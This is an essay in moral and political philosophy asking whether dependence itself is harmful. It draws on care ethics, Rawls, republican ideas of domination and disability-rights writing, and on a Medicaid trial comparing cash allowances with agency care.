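# Is dependence itself harmful? Care ethics, universal interdependence and the sole provider

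## What would it mean for dependence itself to be harmful?

Dependence is needing something that one can get only, or best, through someone else. Infants depend on whoever feeds them, patients on surgeons, and almost everybody in a modern economy on farmers and engineers they will never meet. Philosophers disagree about whether this is harmful. Care ethicists, who build moral theory around giving and receiving care, mostly treat dependence as an ordinary part of life, and Eva Kittay, in *Dependency*, likens resenting it to resenting our dependence on air. Many disability activists reject the label "dependent". Republican political philosophers, whose central concern is one person's unchecked power over another, ask who controls the things people need. The stakes would be much higher if AI systems one day made most of those things and a single company, government or machine decided who received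 them.

Part of the disagreement is about what "dependence" means. In *Four Paradigm Cases of Dependency in Care Relations* (2021), Van der Weele contrasts the philosopher Anita Silvers, who writes of people "consigned to the position of dependence", with Kittay, who writes of "needed dependencies". They use the same vocabulary but draw opposite conclusions. Politicians often use the word more narrowly. In *Varieties of economic dependence* (2021), Cockburn quotes a British think tank, the Centre for Social Justice, which defines an economically dependent person as one who relies on welfare payments to meet basic needs. By that definition, a landlord who lives on rent is not economically dependent. Cockburn replies that the landlord also lives on other people's work, and that his way of life would collapse just as completely as a welfare recipient's if the transfers to him stopped.

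### The terms

*Interdependence and power* (Baldwin, 1980) shows from dictionaries and older writers that the verb "depend" has had two meanings for centuries. In one, a thing depends on whatever affects it, as the price of bread depends on the harvest. In the other, someone relies on another for something that would be hard to give up. A question about harm concerns this second kind of dependence, which is deeper the more someone would lose by ending the relationship.

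Anna-Bella Sicilia, in *What Does It Mean To Depend On Someone?* (Blog of the APA, 2024), does not define dependence by need. She points out that people also depend on one another for whims, and even for things that work against their needs, as when a hunger striker depends on a friend to hide the food. In her account, A depends on B when A expects work of B, in the way that a parent expects a child to do chores, and B treats the expectation as binding. This covers the husband who could cook but expects his wife to do it. The need-based definition still suits the question of harm better, because any harm from dependence should be clearest when the person cannot do without the good. Sicilia also gives a reason to be careful when comparing cases, which is that people more readily call someone dependent if that person is old, disabled or a foreigner, even when the amount of help is the same.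 She borrows an illustration from the sociologist Tom Shakespeare, whose description of a family with cooks, drivers, specialised schools and specialised housing could fit the British royal family.

Interdependence means that people rely on one another, though not always equally. Baldwin retells a story that Norman Angell, a writer on international affairs, published in 1914. Two men are in a leaky boat far from shore, one rowing and the other bailing. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he works harder, and the bailer replies that the rower would then drown too. Few real relationships are so evenly balanced. Cockburn accepts "interdependence" as a description of whole economies but finds it too vague for particular relationships within them, because it leaves out the differences between relying on a spouse and relying on a tax-funded benefit.

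A provider is the person, organisation, state or AI system that supplies a benefit. Its discretion is its freedom to give, change or withhold that benefit. To assess how much discretion a provider has, Cockburn asks whether the supply is systematic, meaning it follows from rules that institutions enforce, or discretionary, meaning somebody decides each time. A statutory pension is near the systematic end, and housekeeping money from a spouse is near the discretionary end.

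Accountability is the ability of recipients, or others acting for them, to demand reasons from a provider and have its decisions corrected. According to the political scientist Mark Bovens in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the provider must be obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor; the forum must be able to question it and pass judgement; and the provider must face possible consequences. Publishing information that nobody in particular scrutinises does not meet this standard, and neither does consulting people before a decision. An ombudsman who cannot punish can meet it, provided that adverse findings lead somebody else to act.

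Exit is a recipient's ability to leave a provider without unbearable loss. The economist Albert Hirschman popularized the term in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, where it covers customers who stop buying and members who resign. Their departure also puts pressure on the provider, because falling revenue prompts managers to look for what went wrong. Complaint, which Hirschman called voice, can have the same effect without anyone leaving. A person who exits no longer depends on that provider but still has the same need.

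### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says that dependence is harmful may mean that it is bad in itself, and can still think it well worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* observes that a buyer would rather have the thing for free, but a purchase worth the money does the buyer no harm on balance. Needing another person might likewise make a life worse in one respect, even if that person's help greatly improves it overall. Defending the claim requires showing that some loss remains once every side effect of dependence is removed, so one clear case of complete dependence without any loss would refute it.

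A more modest claim is that dependence tends to have bad effects. People who need a provider may flatter it, hide their complaints or accept poor bargains, and they suffer if the supply fails. The political theorist Robert Goodin held a view of this kind, writing in a line Cockburn quotes that "the problem of dependency is the problem of exploitation". Dependence could still be harmless in many cases, so a contented patient with a kind nurse is no counterexample, and the sensible response would be to deal with the bad effects.

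Another possibility is that dependence is bad only on certain terms. In *Alienated dependence*, Llaguno argues this about freedom. She holds that dependence does not in itself make people unfree, but that many of today's relations of dependence do, because of how capitalist economies organise them. A person could then need the same good just as badly under two arrangements but be harmed under only one.

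The causal claim and the claim about terms often apply to the same cases, since bad terms are one of the things that can make dependence cause injury. They differ when a provider could mistreat a recipient but never does. If dependence is harmful only through what it causes, the recipient has lost nothing, except perhaps some peace of mind. A republican can reply that she has already lost something because she lives under domination, meaning that someone else has the power to interfere in her choices and she has no effective control over that power.

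Which claim is true matters for policy. Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, tapers off as recipients take paid work, and its supporters present the move into work as a step out of dependence. Cockburn argues that recipients instead exchange dependence on the state for dependence on employers, and that many social reforms are exchanges of this sort. If all dependence were equally bad, recipients would gain nothing from the exchange except any difference in income. If the terms matter, whether they gain also depends on what the employer is allowed to do and what other jobs are available.

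### Keeping the benefit the same

Comparing dependent people with independent ones is hard because dependence grows with benefit. Hirschman observed in 1945, in a passage that Baldwin quotes, that a country's total gain from trade is simply another expression for the impoverishment that a stoppage would inflict on it. Similarly, the more good a provider does someone, the more that person stands to lose, and so the more they depend on the provider. Anyone who compares deeply dependent people with slightly dependent ones is therefore also comparing people who receive a lot with people who receive a little.

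If we compare a patient who gets a vital drug from a sole supplier with the same patient without the drug, the supplier looks beneficial however it behaves, because the comparison measures only the value of the drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example in which a hardware store owner raises the price of a shovel from $15 to $30 after a blizzard. A buyer to whom the shovel is worth more than $30 is better off than with no shovel, but worse off than at the ordinary price. If we make only the first comparison, we miss whatever is unfair in the sale.

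The opposite mistake is to compare the patient with a healthy person. This makes dependence look like a misfortune, but only by counting the harm of the illness as harm from dependence. We need to compare cases in which the person has the same illness and receives the same dose, and only how the dose reaches her differs.

### Ana's medicine

Suppose Ana has an illness that a daily dose of medicine keeps fully in check, and she would die within weeks without it. Her sister, a chemist, might make it for her. She might buy it from competing pharmacies, or receive it from a public service with a legal duty to supply it. Or she might get it free from one company, whose AI systems make everything and which answers to nobody. In all four cases the dose is the same and arrives on time every day of her life. When she buys from the pharmacies, her income is higher by exactly what they charge, so money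 doesn't affect the comparison.

| Provider | Alternatives | Discretion | Redress | What it needs from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister | Perhaps none | Wide, though affection restrains it | Complaint, pressure from relatives | Affection, company, help in return |
| Competing pharmacies | Several | Each can refuse her or raise its price | Going to another pharmacy, consumer law | Her custom, a small part of their income |
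| Public service | Few or none | Narrow, since the law fixes what she is due | Appeals, courts, elected representatives | Her taxes and vote, among millions |
| The company | None | Complete | None | Nothing |

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) explained in *Power-Dependence Relations* how the first and last of these differences affect power. A party's dependence on another increases with how much it wants what the other controls, and decreases with how easily it could get the same thing elsewhere. The power of a over b equals the dependence of b on a, which Emerson wrote as Pab = Dba. Ana wants her medicine equally badly in all four arrangements. But any one pharmacy has little power over her, because the next one stocks the same dose, while the company has all the power that her need can give it. Ana has some power over her sister, who would miss her, but none over the company, which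 would not. The difference between the provider's power and Ana's is therefore largest with the company.

Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance that one side could overcome if it tried, and he left open whether merely having it harms the weaker side. His two variables also do little to distinguish the company from the public service, which may also have no rivals and would be little affected by losing one taxpayer. The law does distinguish them, and Goodin's conditions for an exploitable dependency, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take account of this. The relationship must be unequal, the weaker party must need the resource, she must have to get it from one particular provider, and that provider must have discretion over it. Only the company meets all four conditions without qualification. The pharmacies fail the third and the public service fails the fourth.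 The sister meets most of them, though her attachment to Ana makes the relationship less unequal.

Even so, if something is wrong there, "exploitation" may be the wrong word for it. To exploit someone is to gain by taking unfair advantage of them. The company gives the medicine away and has no use for Ana's money, work or goodwill. A critic of the fourth arrangement therefore has to find a harm other than the company taking too much from her.

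If Ana is worse off in all four arrangements than someone without the illness, her need for the medicine might be enough to explain it, since she must take the dose, remember it and plan around it whoever supplies it. To separate need from dependence, we can compare her with a neighbour who has the same illness but grows the medicine on her windowsill, with no more trouble than Ana takes to collect hers. If the two fare equally well, the illness accounts for the shortfall. If Ana does worse than the neighbour under every provider, there is a case that dependence itself harms her. If she does worse only when the company is the provider, its terms explain the difference.

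These arrangements differ in several respects. Ana's sister brings companionship along with the dose, and perhaps claims on Ana's time. Cockburn notes that reliance on particular people can carry duties of housework or emotional care, whereas reliance on institutions tends to bring forms and appointments. The company supplies everything Ana uses, so the breadth of her dependence could explain a bad result in the fourth case. We can test these explanations by changing one feature at a time. Suppose a public service with the same legal duties also supplies everything Ana uses. We can then ask whether her position is as bad as it is under the company. Or suppose a court can make the company explain a refusal and reverse it, while Ana's dose, the company's monopoly and its indifference to losing her as a customer stay the same. If that improves her position, the lack of accountability was part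 of the harm.

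## Why do care ethicists say that dependence is ordinary and not shameful?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes the great-souled man, who has every virtue and knows exactly what he is worth. He likes to confer benefits but is ashamed to receive them, because Aristotle thinks giving is the mark of a superior and receiving the mark of an inferior. If someone does him a service, he repays more than he got, so that his benefactor ends up in his debt. He also remembers the good he has done better than the good others have done him. Aristotle did not think that anyone could live well alone, and the happy man in the same book has friends and fellow citizens, but the great-souled man minds being the inferior in an exchange.

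Alasdair MacIntyre follows Aristotle in much of his ethics, but in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) he calls the self-sufficiency of Aristotle's great-souled man an illusion, common among the rich and powerful. He argues that children act on whatever they want until other people teach them to stand back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a good reason to act. Adults owe their ability to think for themselves to others, and they still need friends to correct their mistakes. They can seldom give back to the people who helped them most, and may instead owe help to someone who never gave them anything, such as a stranger with a severe disability who will never return it. MacIntyre infers that receiving takes virtues of its own, which he calls virtues of acknowledged dependence. They include gratitude that does not become a burden, and courtesy towards an ungracious giver. He found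 the opposite of the great-souled man's attitude in a prayer by Thomas Aquinas, who asks God to let him share gladly what he has and ask humbly for what he needs.

Kittay draws on a history of the word "dependency" by the philosopher Nancy Fraser and the historian Linda Gordon. In their account, "independence" first described elites who could command the services of others, so a lord counted as independent but his servants did not. As wage labour and the vote spread, the word came to cover anyone who earned enough to keep a family. Laws and conventions shut women out of this status, and paupers lacked it because they had no wages. Later, people began to treat the lack of independence as a shameful flaw of character, taking welfare as a sign of laziness and emotional dependence as a sign of weakness. When the presidential candidate Mitt Romney called 47% of Americans "dependent" in 2012, many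 people took it as an insult.

### From the infant to the carer

Kittay argues that some dependence is biological, and not only a product of the laws, wages and attitudes in Fraser and Gordon's history. This "inevitable dependency" comes with being human, as in infancy, illness, some disabilities and frail old age. Kittay (1995) argues that each of us goes through at least one period of "utter dependency", that accident and disease make even the most independent people potential dependents, and that no culture can last beyond a generation without meeting the needs that result. Customs and prejudices can ease or aggravate these dependencies but cannot abolish them. She adds that a dependent person needs a lasting relationship with a carer, because who gives the care often matters as much as the care itself. Ana's medicine was simpler in this respect, since the dose was the same whoever supplied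 it.

A woman who feeds, washes and lifts another person all day has less time to earn money or look after herself, so she comes to need support too. Kittay and the legal theorist Martha Fineman call this derivative dependency. In *The Neutered Mother* (1995), Fineman distinguished it from inevitable dependency, which she considers universal. Derivative dependency affects only those who do the caring, and its severity depends on workplaces, families and the law. A society could pay carers enough to keep them out of poverty, but infants would still need care. Fineman objects that states leave the carer to depend on her family, and in practice often on a husband's wage, although employers and the state also benefit from the children she raises.

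Kittay's main book, *Love's Labor* (1999), explains why this puts the carer in a weak position at home. She borrows an idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who described the household as a place where people gain by cooperating but disagree over how to share the gains. Whoever would be worse off if cooperation broke down has less bargaining power. A mother with a small child and no wages would do badly after a separation, while her husband would keep his salary. Her attachment to the child also makes it harder to leave. In Emerson's terms, caring for the child has increased her dependence on her husband, and so his power over her. Nobody is to blame for the infant's need, but it can make an adult depend on one provider whom she has no good way to leave.

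Kittay's remedy is "doulia", a word she adapted from "doula", a person who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. In Careful Thinking's *Disability, dependency, and care*, a podcast interview from the summer of 2026, she describes care as nested relationships. The carer needs support, her supporter needs support too, and so on outwards to the whole society. *Love's Labor* makes this a principle of fairness. Ordinary reciprocity requires a person who receives help to help in return, which an infant cannot do. Under doulia, other people support the carer instead, because everyone has benefited from such care and is, in Kittay's phrase, "some mother's child". If a baby deserves that care, so does the adult who gives it. She may have to put off her own needs for a while, but nobody may expect her to sacrifice them altogether.

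One objection to this scheme is that it connects the dependent person to society only through the carer. *Private Dependence, Public Personhood* (2014) argues that Kittay's nested obligations produce two tiers of justice, with the relationship between carer and dependent treated as private and prior to politics. The paper would start instead from the disabled person's membership of the political community. The difference matters most when care is bad. If society's duty is to support the carer, and only the carer has a duty to the disabled person, it is unclear who he can complain to when she treats him badly. Kittay could give him a direct claim on society without giving up doulia, since the carer's right to support does not cancel his right to be treated well.

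### Rawls's fully cooperating citizens

Kittay's main target in political philosophy is John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice would be fair for a society of free and equal citizens. The University of Waterloo lecture notes *Kittay’s critique of Rawls* reproduce the relevant passages from Rawls. He pictures citizens as "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life" and sets aside people whose disabilities would prevent them from ever contributing in the normal way. He says philosophers should first build the theory and then see whether it extends to these people. He accepts that philosophers may have to reject the theory if it does not.

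Kittay objects that Rawls leaves a large part of life out of his theory by assuming that citizens cooperate fully over a complete life. Nobody does, because every life begins in infancy and many end in frailty. Carers don't fit the assumption well either, since someone who must meet another person's needs at any hour is not free to pursue her own plans in the way Rawls's citizen is. In *Love's Labor* she calls the independent individual a fiction created by men privileged enough to pass the care of dependents on to others.

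Rawls did concede a good deal, largely in response to feminist critics. As the Waterloo notes show, he counted raising children as socially necessary labour. He wrote that if women's larger share of this work is a main cause of their inequality, society must either equalise the shares or compensate women, and he mentioned a proposal to entitle a wife to an equal share of what her husband earns during the marriage. That would reduce her derivative dependency, but only while she has a husband with an income. It would not help a single mother, or a daughter who gives up work to nurse her father. Rawls also defended universal health care because it returns people to work, a reason that does not apply to anyone who will never work.

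To repair the theory, Kittay proposes adding care to Rawls's list of primary goods, the things citizens need whatever their plans, such as basic liberties and income. She also proposes a third principle of justice that would distribute care according to need and require institutions to support caregivers. Patheos' *For Mother's Day*, a blog essay drawing on the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin, replies that neither change is necessary. It argues that Rawls already makes people consider everyone's interests by having them choose principles without knowing who they will be, and that his account of how children acquire a sense of justice begins with loving parents.

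The reply seems too quick on both points. People who do not know their place in society will provide for dependents only if they think they might become dependents or carers, but Rawls tells them to assume they will be fully cooperating members. Parental love may explain how children learn justice, but it does not settle what society owes the parents. A theory could drop the assumption of full cooperation and still be Rawlsian, and it might then answer much of Kittay's case.

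### Relations between unequals

*The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (Kittay, 2011) takes up a related complaint about theories of justice from the philosopher Annette Baier. Baier wrote that such theories pretend weaker people are equals, treating children as future adults and the dying as their earlier, stronger selves. She granted that the pretence may protect people, but argued that it hides the question of how to behave towards those with more or less power than we have, and that people trained only to deal with equals may become unfit to deal with anyone else. Kittay points out that adults also face unequal power whenever they are ill or deal with an expert who knows far more than they do.

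Care ethics begins with these relationships, many of which nobody chose, such as a child's relationship with its parents. Rights theorists ask whether someone violated a claim, while care ethicists tend to ask whether anyone noticed a need and responded to it. Care ethicists also count the breaking of a valued connection as a harm in itself. This makes them readier than most philosophers to see something good in dependence. Carol Gilligan, the psychologist whose work on moral development launched care ethics in the 1980s, asked high-school girls to define dependence. Some defined it as the opposite of independence, and others as the opposite of isolation. By the first definition, needing people less is an achievement, but by the second, a person who needs nobody may simply be alone.

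Kittay illustrates the second meaning with the comedian Richard Pryor, who developed multiple sclerosis and told an astonished interviewer that the disease was the best thing that had ever happened to him. He had lived without trusting anyone, and had to learn to trust once he could not cross a room without help. This is one man's account, and it could have turned out so well only because the people he relied on deserved his trust. A person can also be both dependent and isolated. A housebound patient who gets every meal from a machine depends on it completely and may not speak to anyone for weeks, and a healthy woman can have close friends whom she does not need for anything. The good in Pryor's story is the relationship that dependence led him to. Ana would not get that good from her company, which delivers the dose but seeks no relationship with her.

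### What the universality of dependence proves

Written out in steps, the argument that links Kittay's biology to the question of shame is roughly this:

1. Every person depends completely on others in infancy, and illness, injury or old age can return anyone to that condition.
2. No society can prevent this, although it can make the condition easier or harder to bear.
3. A need that belongs to human life in this way is nobody's fault and does not make one person inferior to another.
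4. Receiving help is shameful only if it reveals a fault or an inferiority.
5. So there is nothing shameful in inevitable dependency.

The great-souled man would probably object to the third step. He might say that everyone was once a baby, but most grown men can dress themselves, and one who cannot is visibly worse off than his neighbours. Kittay answers that a stroke could put him in the same position tomorrow. His independence is therefore partly luck, and it would be odd to rank people by that kind of luck. The argument is strong here because it removes Aristotle's reason for the shame.

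The fourth step is weaker, because people feel ashamed for reasons other than inferiority. Most people want to use the toilet alone, even though everyone has the same bodily needs. An adult who needs help with it may feel exposed without believing he is a lesser person. Reminding him that dependence is universal won't help him much, though a tactful carer might. Kittay writes that affection can turn such tasks into occasions of trust for both people. This is plausible for some relationships, but it is a lot to expect of an assistant on a short shift.

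Dependence can also be universal without being inevitable. All the subjects of an absolute monarch depend on his goodwill, and sharing that dependence doesn't improve their position. The argument covers infancy and illness because no arrangement of society could abolish them, but it gives no reason to accept dependence that laws or markets create and could undo. Kittay agrees, saying that unjust institutions produce many kinds of dependence that are unnecessary and stultifying. A carer has no reason to be ashamed of her derivative dependency, but Kittay still considers it a burden that society ought to relieve.

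Even where the argument works, it shows only that dependence is not shameful. Dependence could still be harmful, because many things that happen to everyone are bad for them. Kittay herself mentions death, which is inevitable and which people dread. She contrasts it with the need for food, which is just as inevitable but which people have turned into family meals, art and a source of identity. The comparison shows that a need can lead to good things. Someone who thinks dependence is bad in itself can accept this and say that dependence is still a loss, though the good things outweigh it.

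Kittay also admits that dependence sometimes involves a loss. Depending on another person, "or even on a piece of equipment", can leave someone "frustrated, angry, and feeling helpless". She adds that this can affect disabled and nondisabled people alike, and that it is separate from the stigma and the blow to self-worth. So some of the bad experience would remain even if nobody thought dependence was shameful.

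The mention of equipment hints at the cause. A woman stuck on a stairlift between two floors may well be furious, even though the lift makes no choices and cannot dominate her. She is frustrated because she needs to get upstairs and can do nothing about it, and she would feel much the same if she had built the lift herself. Ana's neighbour, who grows her own medicine, would be just as helpless if the plant died. The concession therefore shows that it can hurt to need something one cannot control, whether a person or a machine supplies it, but not that needing another person is harmful in itself. Kittay's proposal of "managed dependence" and the disability movement's objection to being called dependent are both about how much control the person keeps.

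### Unequal power without domination

In *Love's Labor*, Kittay distinguishes inequality of power from domination. She treats inequality as a standing feature of relationships in which one person cares for another who cannot manage alone. If unequal power were always wrong, such care would always be wrong too. Domination, as she uses the word, is the illegitimate exercise of power over someone, against that person's interests, and a good carer avoids it. Carers can also be dominated, because they are often poor and badly protected, and a demanding patient or employer can take advantage of their sense of responsibility.

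A nurse who carries a confused patient away from a fire uses power over him, but nobody would call it abuse. In *Caregiving and the Abuse of Power*, Walsh (2019) sides with Kittay in arguing that power over the person cared for is not an undesirable feature of good caring relationships. Walsh attributes the risk of misuse to the nature of caregiving, not the nature of power. If that is right, attempts to make carer and patient equally powerful would not address the source of the risk, and might prevent the carer from rescuing a patient in danger.

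Kittay uses "domination" for something a carer does, whereas republicans use it for the position of being under a power one cannot control. For example, a devoted nurse in a remote house could neglect her patient for years without anyone finding out, but never would. By Kittay's definition, the nurse has more power than the patient but does not dominate him, because she only uses that power for his good. By the republican definition, he is already dominated, because he cannot control her power. Kittay has shown that unequal power is compatible with good care, and republicans can agree, because they object to the patient's lack of control over that power.

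Her definition also leaves open who decides whether the carer is acting in the patient's interests. If only the carer decides, honest mistakes and self-deception will go uncorrected, especially when the patient cannot speak. An outsider with the authority to step in would help. In practice that outsider has often been the state, which can also supply the money that doulia requires.

Kittay has recently become less sure about the state. In an interview on the podcast Careful Thinking, released after 1 June 2026 and some 27 years after *Love's Labor*, she says that she never expected the state to be the only form of doulia but did think of it as the ultimate one, and that this "might not be good given the structure of power". She would keep the state at some distance from caring relationships. She was influenced by disability advocates, who have long discussed caring communities in which people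 who need care also give it, and by people of colour, who have often had reason to distrust the state's intentions.

She does not offer these communities as a solution. Disabled people who look after one another often still need a non-disabled person nearby for certain tasks, and she says she doesn't know how else support could be organised. The puzzle, as she describes it, is how to insist on support without letting those who give it dominate. This is the problem of the wife and the breadwinner on a larger scale. If the state paid every carer, they would no longer depend on husbands, but they would depend on the state, which could cut the payments or attach conditions. Carers could at least vote against such a government or take it to court, while the wife could do neither about her husband's wages.

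## Is it needing help that harms people, or having no say over it?

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, disabled Americans founded the independent living movement to win control over their own lives, with whatever help that required. Most of the founders were young and had physical impairments. They demanded accessible transport, housing, schools and workplaces, and personal assistants who would take instructions from the people they assisted. Judy Heumann, one of the founders, wrote that independence meant making one's own decisions, "a mind process not contingent upon a normal body", rather than "doing things physically alone" (quoted in Kittay).

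A woman who cannot get out of bed without help is dependent in the everyday sense, whoever lifts her. For Heumann, she is independent if she tells an assistant to come at seven, but not if an agency tells her to expect somebody between eight and eleven. Her need is the same in both cases, so if she is worse off with the agency, the need cannot be the reason.

Doing something alone can even leave a person with less control over the rest of their life. Irving Zola, a sociologist and disability activist, took pride in getting places "under my own steam", but he came to think that this had reduced his social and psychological independence. Kittay reports that the independence he really wanted was the quality of life he could have with help.

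### How institutions create dependency

In *Social Policy and Disability*, the British sociologist Mike Oliver (1988) tried to explain why disabled people so often lack this control. He accepted that they rely on others more than most people do, but he saw this as only a difference of degree, since everyone in an industrial society relies on others. He blamed the rest of their dependency on economic life, legislation and the professions.

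Oliver's history begins with the factory. Many disabled people had worked in trades where they could set their own pace, and they could not keep up with machines and fixed hours. Workhouses and asylums took in those who dropped out. Governments later tried to make disabled workers more attractive to employers, but they did not change the workplaces. Oliver complained that Ford could not claim a grant for making its assembly line usable by everybody.

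The welfare services then took over many of the decisions that were left. Professionals decided when someone could have help dressing or using the toilet, and employers' rules and union practices limited what each helper would do. Children at special schools had operations when it suited the hospital and missed lessons for physiotherapy. Oliver thought that children who grew up this way learned to see themselves as ill. Adults who turned down unsuitable help risked a reputation for having a chip on their shoulder. Oliver's example was a wheelchair designed by Lord Snowdon, which nobody with paralysis could use.

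Oliver also observed that professionals depend on disabled people for their jobs and salaries. This seems true, but a therapist can usually afford to lose any one client, while the client may have no other therapist. Disabled people would have to act together to use the professionals' dependence, which is roughly what the movement set out to do.

The word "dependency" covers two effects in Oliver's argument. Some arrangements create needs that a person would not otherwise have. A wheelchair user who has to ask for a lift because the buses have steps would not need to ask if the buses had ramps. Other arrangements leave the need as it is but take away the person's say over how it is met. A man who cannot use his arms will need somebody to feed him in any society, but he need not eat at half past four because his assistant's shift ends at five. Control over his assistants could let him choose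 when to eat, but the same control would not get the wheelchair user onto a bus. Oliver's history gives good reason to think both effects are common, though we cannot tell from it how much of anyone's unhappiness comes from either.

Anita Silvers argued that the helping relationship itself can harm the person being helped. In her view, people have to profess incompetence to get help and then behave meekly to keep it, so that "submissiveness remains the price of good treatment". A kind helper would not remove this pressure, because the recipient would still have to stay on good terms with the helper.

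Kittay concedes much of this when she compares care with farming. We depend on farmers but hardly ever meet them, and they have no say in when we eat. A carer, by contrast, shares the disabled person's home and handles the most private parts of the day, and officials decide whether the disabled person gets any care and of what kind. Kittay calls this an intrusion that can be oppressive, and she thinks it offends dignity when it turns the disabled person into a supplicant.

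The pressure Silvers describes, however, comes from the helper's discretion, which can vary while the need stays the same. A recipient who can dismiss an assistant and hire another has less reason to flatter the assistant. But the recipient may still have to profess incompetence to the official who assesses how much help they qualify for, and a yearly reassessment would bring that pressure back each time. Control over the assistant therefore addresses only part of Silvers's complaint unless the recipient also has a secure right to the help.

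### Kittay's reply

Kittay's main objection is that not everyone can have control. Some disabled people do need the "looking after" that campaigners derided. Her daughter Sesha does not speak and cannot walk or do anything else for herself without help. Kittay wants everyone to have as much self-determination as possible, but some impairments affect the capacity for self-determination itself, just as others affect walking or sight. If a dignified life requires making one's own decisions, people like Sesha cannot have a dignified life.

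She also distrusts the financial case for independence. The British Council of Organisations of Disabled People wrote that creating dependency was "bad news for disabled people and the public purse", and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 lists among its findings the billions of dollars lost to dependency and nonproductivity. Such arguments appeal to politicians and counter the image of disabled people as burdens. But, like Rawls's case for health care, they give no reason to help people who can never work, and they count against giving people control over their own lives when that costs more.

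Her third worry is about the assistant. If independence is a "mind process", Kittay asks, who does the "body things", the washing, dressing and toileting? The assistant, who is more often a woman than a man, can easily be overlooked, along with her wages and her own wishes. This objection is about the burden that control can place on the assistant, and control could still be good for the person who has it. Dividing the control can settle part of the conflict. The disabled person can decide when to get up and what to wear, while employment law limits the assistant's hours and entitles her to notice. Some conflict will remain, because a person who wants to go to bed at midnight needs an assistant who will work late.

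Kittay proposes "managed dependence" as a better description of the aim. She takes the idea of managing dependence from Margret Baltes, a psychologist who studied frail old people in supported housing. Some of them accepted help with things they could still do alone with great effort, and saved their energy for things they enjoyed more. A man who needs an hour to get dressed might let somebody else dress him in five minutes so he can spend the morning with his friends. Kittay says that Zola did much the same and called it independence.

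For someone like Zola, then, the two terms differ mostly in wording. The newer one has advantages for Sesha, because it requires nothing she cannot do and bases her claim to support on the dependence everybody shares, not on what she might earn. But unlike Heumann's definition, it doesn't specify who does the managing. A nursing home that wakes all its residents at six is also managing their dependence, so people who can decide for themselves have good reason to insist on a term that specifies that they do the managing.

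### Four people to generalise from

Van der Weele thinks authors disagree about dependency partly because each generalises from a different sort of person. He calls these people paradigm cases, a phrase he borrows from Kittay, and finds four of them in the literature on care.

Many care ethicists begin with the infant, an example that makes dependence look universal and care look plainly good but is a poor guide to unequal power between adults. Few people object when a father overrules his two-year-old about bedtime, but a home care worker who did the same to a forty-year-old woman would wrong her. Healthy children also outgrow their dependence, whereas many disabled people never will.

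Oliver and Silvers had in mind a physically disabled person who could run her own life if institutions and helpers let her. In her case, dependency looks like something other people impose, and care looks like one way they impose it. The example shows what it feels like to be powerless, but it also sets a standard that Sesha cannot meet and draws attention away from the assistant.

Kittay's case is a person with a profound intellectual disability. This person needs help with everything for life, so somebody has to organise care that will continue after the parents die. Van der Weele warns that this example can hide what dependent people do for themselves. They object, refuse and sometimes hit out. The political theorist Stacy Simplican has written about autistic people who are intensely vulnerable and also able to hurt their carers.

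Judith Butler's writing offers the example of a refugee. A refugee may be healthy and need only what everyone needs, such as food, shelter and a doctor, but she depends on strangers and on institutions that can refuse her. Butler concludes that care can itself be a means of aggression. Van der Weele finds this useful for understanding politics but not for telling good care from bad, a distinction that matters a great deal to someone who needs care every day.

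In 1997 the British writer Jenny Morris argued that care and empowerment were incompatible, because the practice of caring had led people to see disabled people as powerless. Four years later she described a young man at a residential school whose parents, teachers and care staff all said that he could not indicate yes or no. After he left, she met him again at a day centre, where he was taking an active part in relationships with staff and other young people. The staff there had assumed that he had a right to communicate and had looked for ways to make it possible. Morris still wanted to challenge the social causes of dependency, but she no longer thought that care and empowerment were incompatible.

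His story supports both sides. He depended entirely on other people to find a way for him to communicate, as Kittay would expect. But the school had also made him look far less capable than he was, as Oliver would expect, and anyone who had met him only there might have concluded that he couldn't direct his own care. A person judged unable to do so may really be unable, or others may not have tried hard enough to find out what he wants.

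Van der Weele adds that authors may choose the example that suits the conclusion they already favour. If so, no example can settle the dispute. The four cases also differ in both the need and who controls the help, so comparing an infant with a refugee cannot show which of the two causes the harm. A better test would take people with similar needs and vary how much say they have over the help.

### Budgets instead of agencies

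The largest test of this kind took place in Arkansas, New Jersey and Florida between 1998 and 2003. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for help at home with tasks such as bathing and dressing. Normally an agency chooses the worker and sets the timetable. The Cash and Counseling programme instead gave people a monthly allowance, which they could use to hire anyone they liked, including relatives, or to buy equipment. Carlson, Dale and colleagues (2005) evaluated the programme in *Effect of Consumer Direction on Adults' Personal Care and Well-Being*. After a first interview, the researchers randomly assigned 5,581 adult volunteers to the allowance or to ordinary agency care. Nine months later, they interviewed 4,751 of them, or proxies answering for them.

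The allowance was based on the value of each person's care plan or past claims, so in principle both groups were entitled to about the same amount of care. The median allowance was $313 a month in Arkansas, $829 in Florida and $1,097 in New Jersey. Recipients had to write a spending plan, and counsellors helped them with it and checked on their health. Anyone unwilling or unable to manage the money could appoint a representative.

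The table gives the results for younger adults (under 65 in Arkansas and New Jersey, under 60 in Florida). In each cell, the first percentage is for the allowance group and the second is for the agency group. The last two rows cover only people who had a paid carer.

| Outcome after nine months | Arkansas | New Jersey | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received any paid care | 94.5 v 67.8 | 91.6 v 78.7 | 76.4 v 64.2 |
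| Very satisfied with care arrangements | 71.0 v 41.9 | 51.9 v 35.0 | 68.2 v 48.0 |
| Very satisfied with life | 43.4 v 22.9 | 37.5 v 21.0 | 63.5 v 50.2 |
| Unmet need for help with daily living | 25.8 v 41.0 | 46.1 v 54.5 | 26.7 v 33.8 |
| Neglected by a paid carer | 14.1 v 33.5 | 20.9 v 33.6 | 18.6 v 22.8 |
| Given unwanted help by a paid carer | 40.2 v 36.9 | 34.8 v 42.6 | 38.6 v 34.7 |

These differences are large for a change in who holds the budget. In Arkansas, almost twice as many people in the allowance group were very satisfied with their lives. The figures probably understate the allowance's effect, because the researchers counted everyone assigned to it, including many who never received it. In Florida, only 54% of the younger allowance group were getting the money at nine months. Older people gained too. Among those over 65 in New Jersey, 47.1% of the allowance group were very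 satisfied with life, against 25.3% of the agency group.

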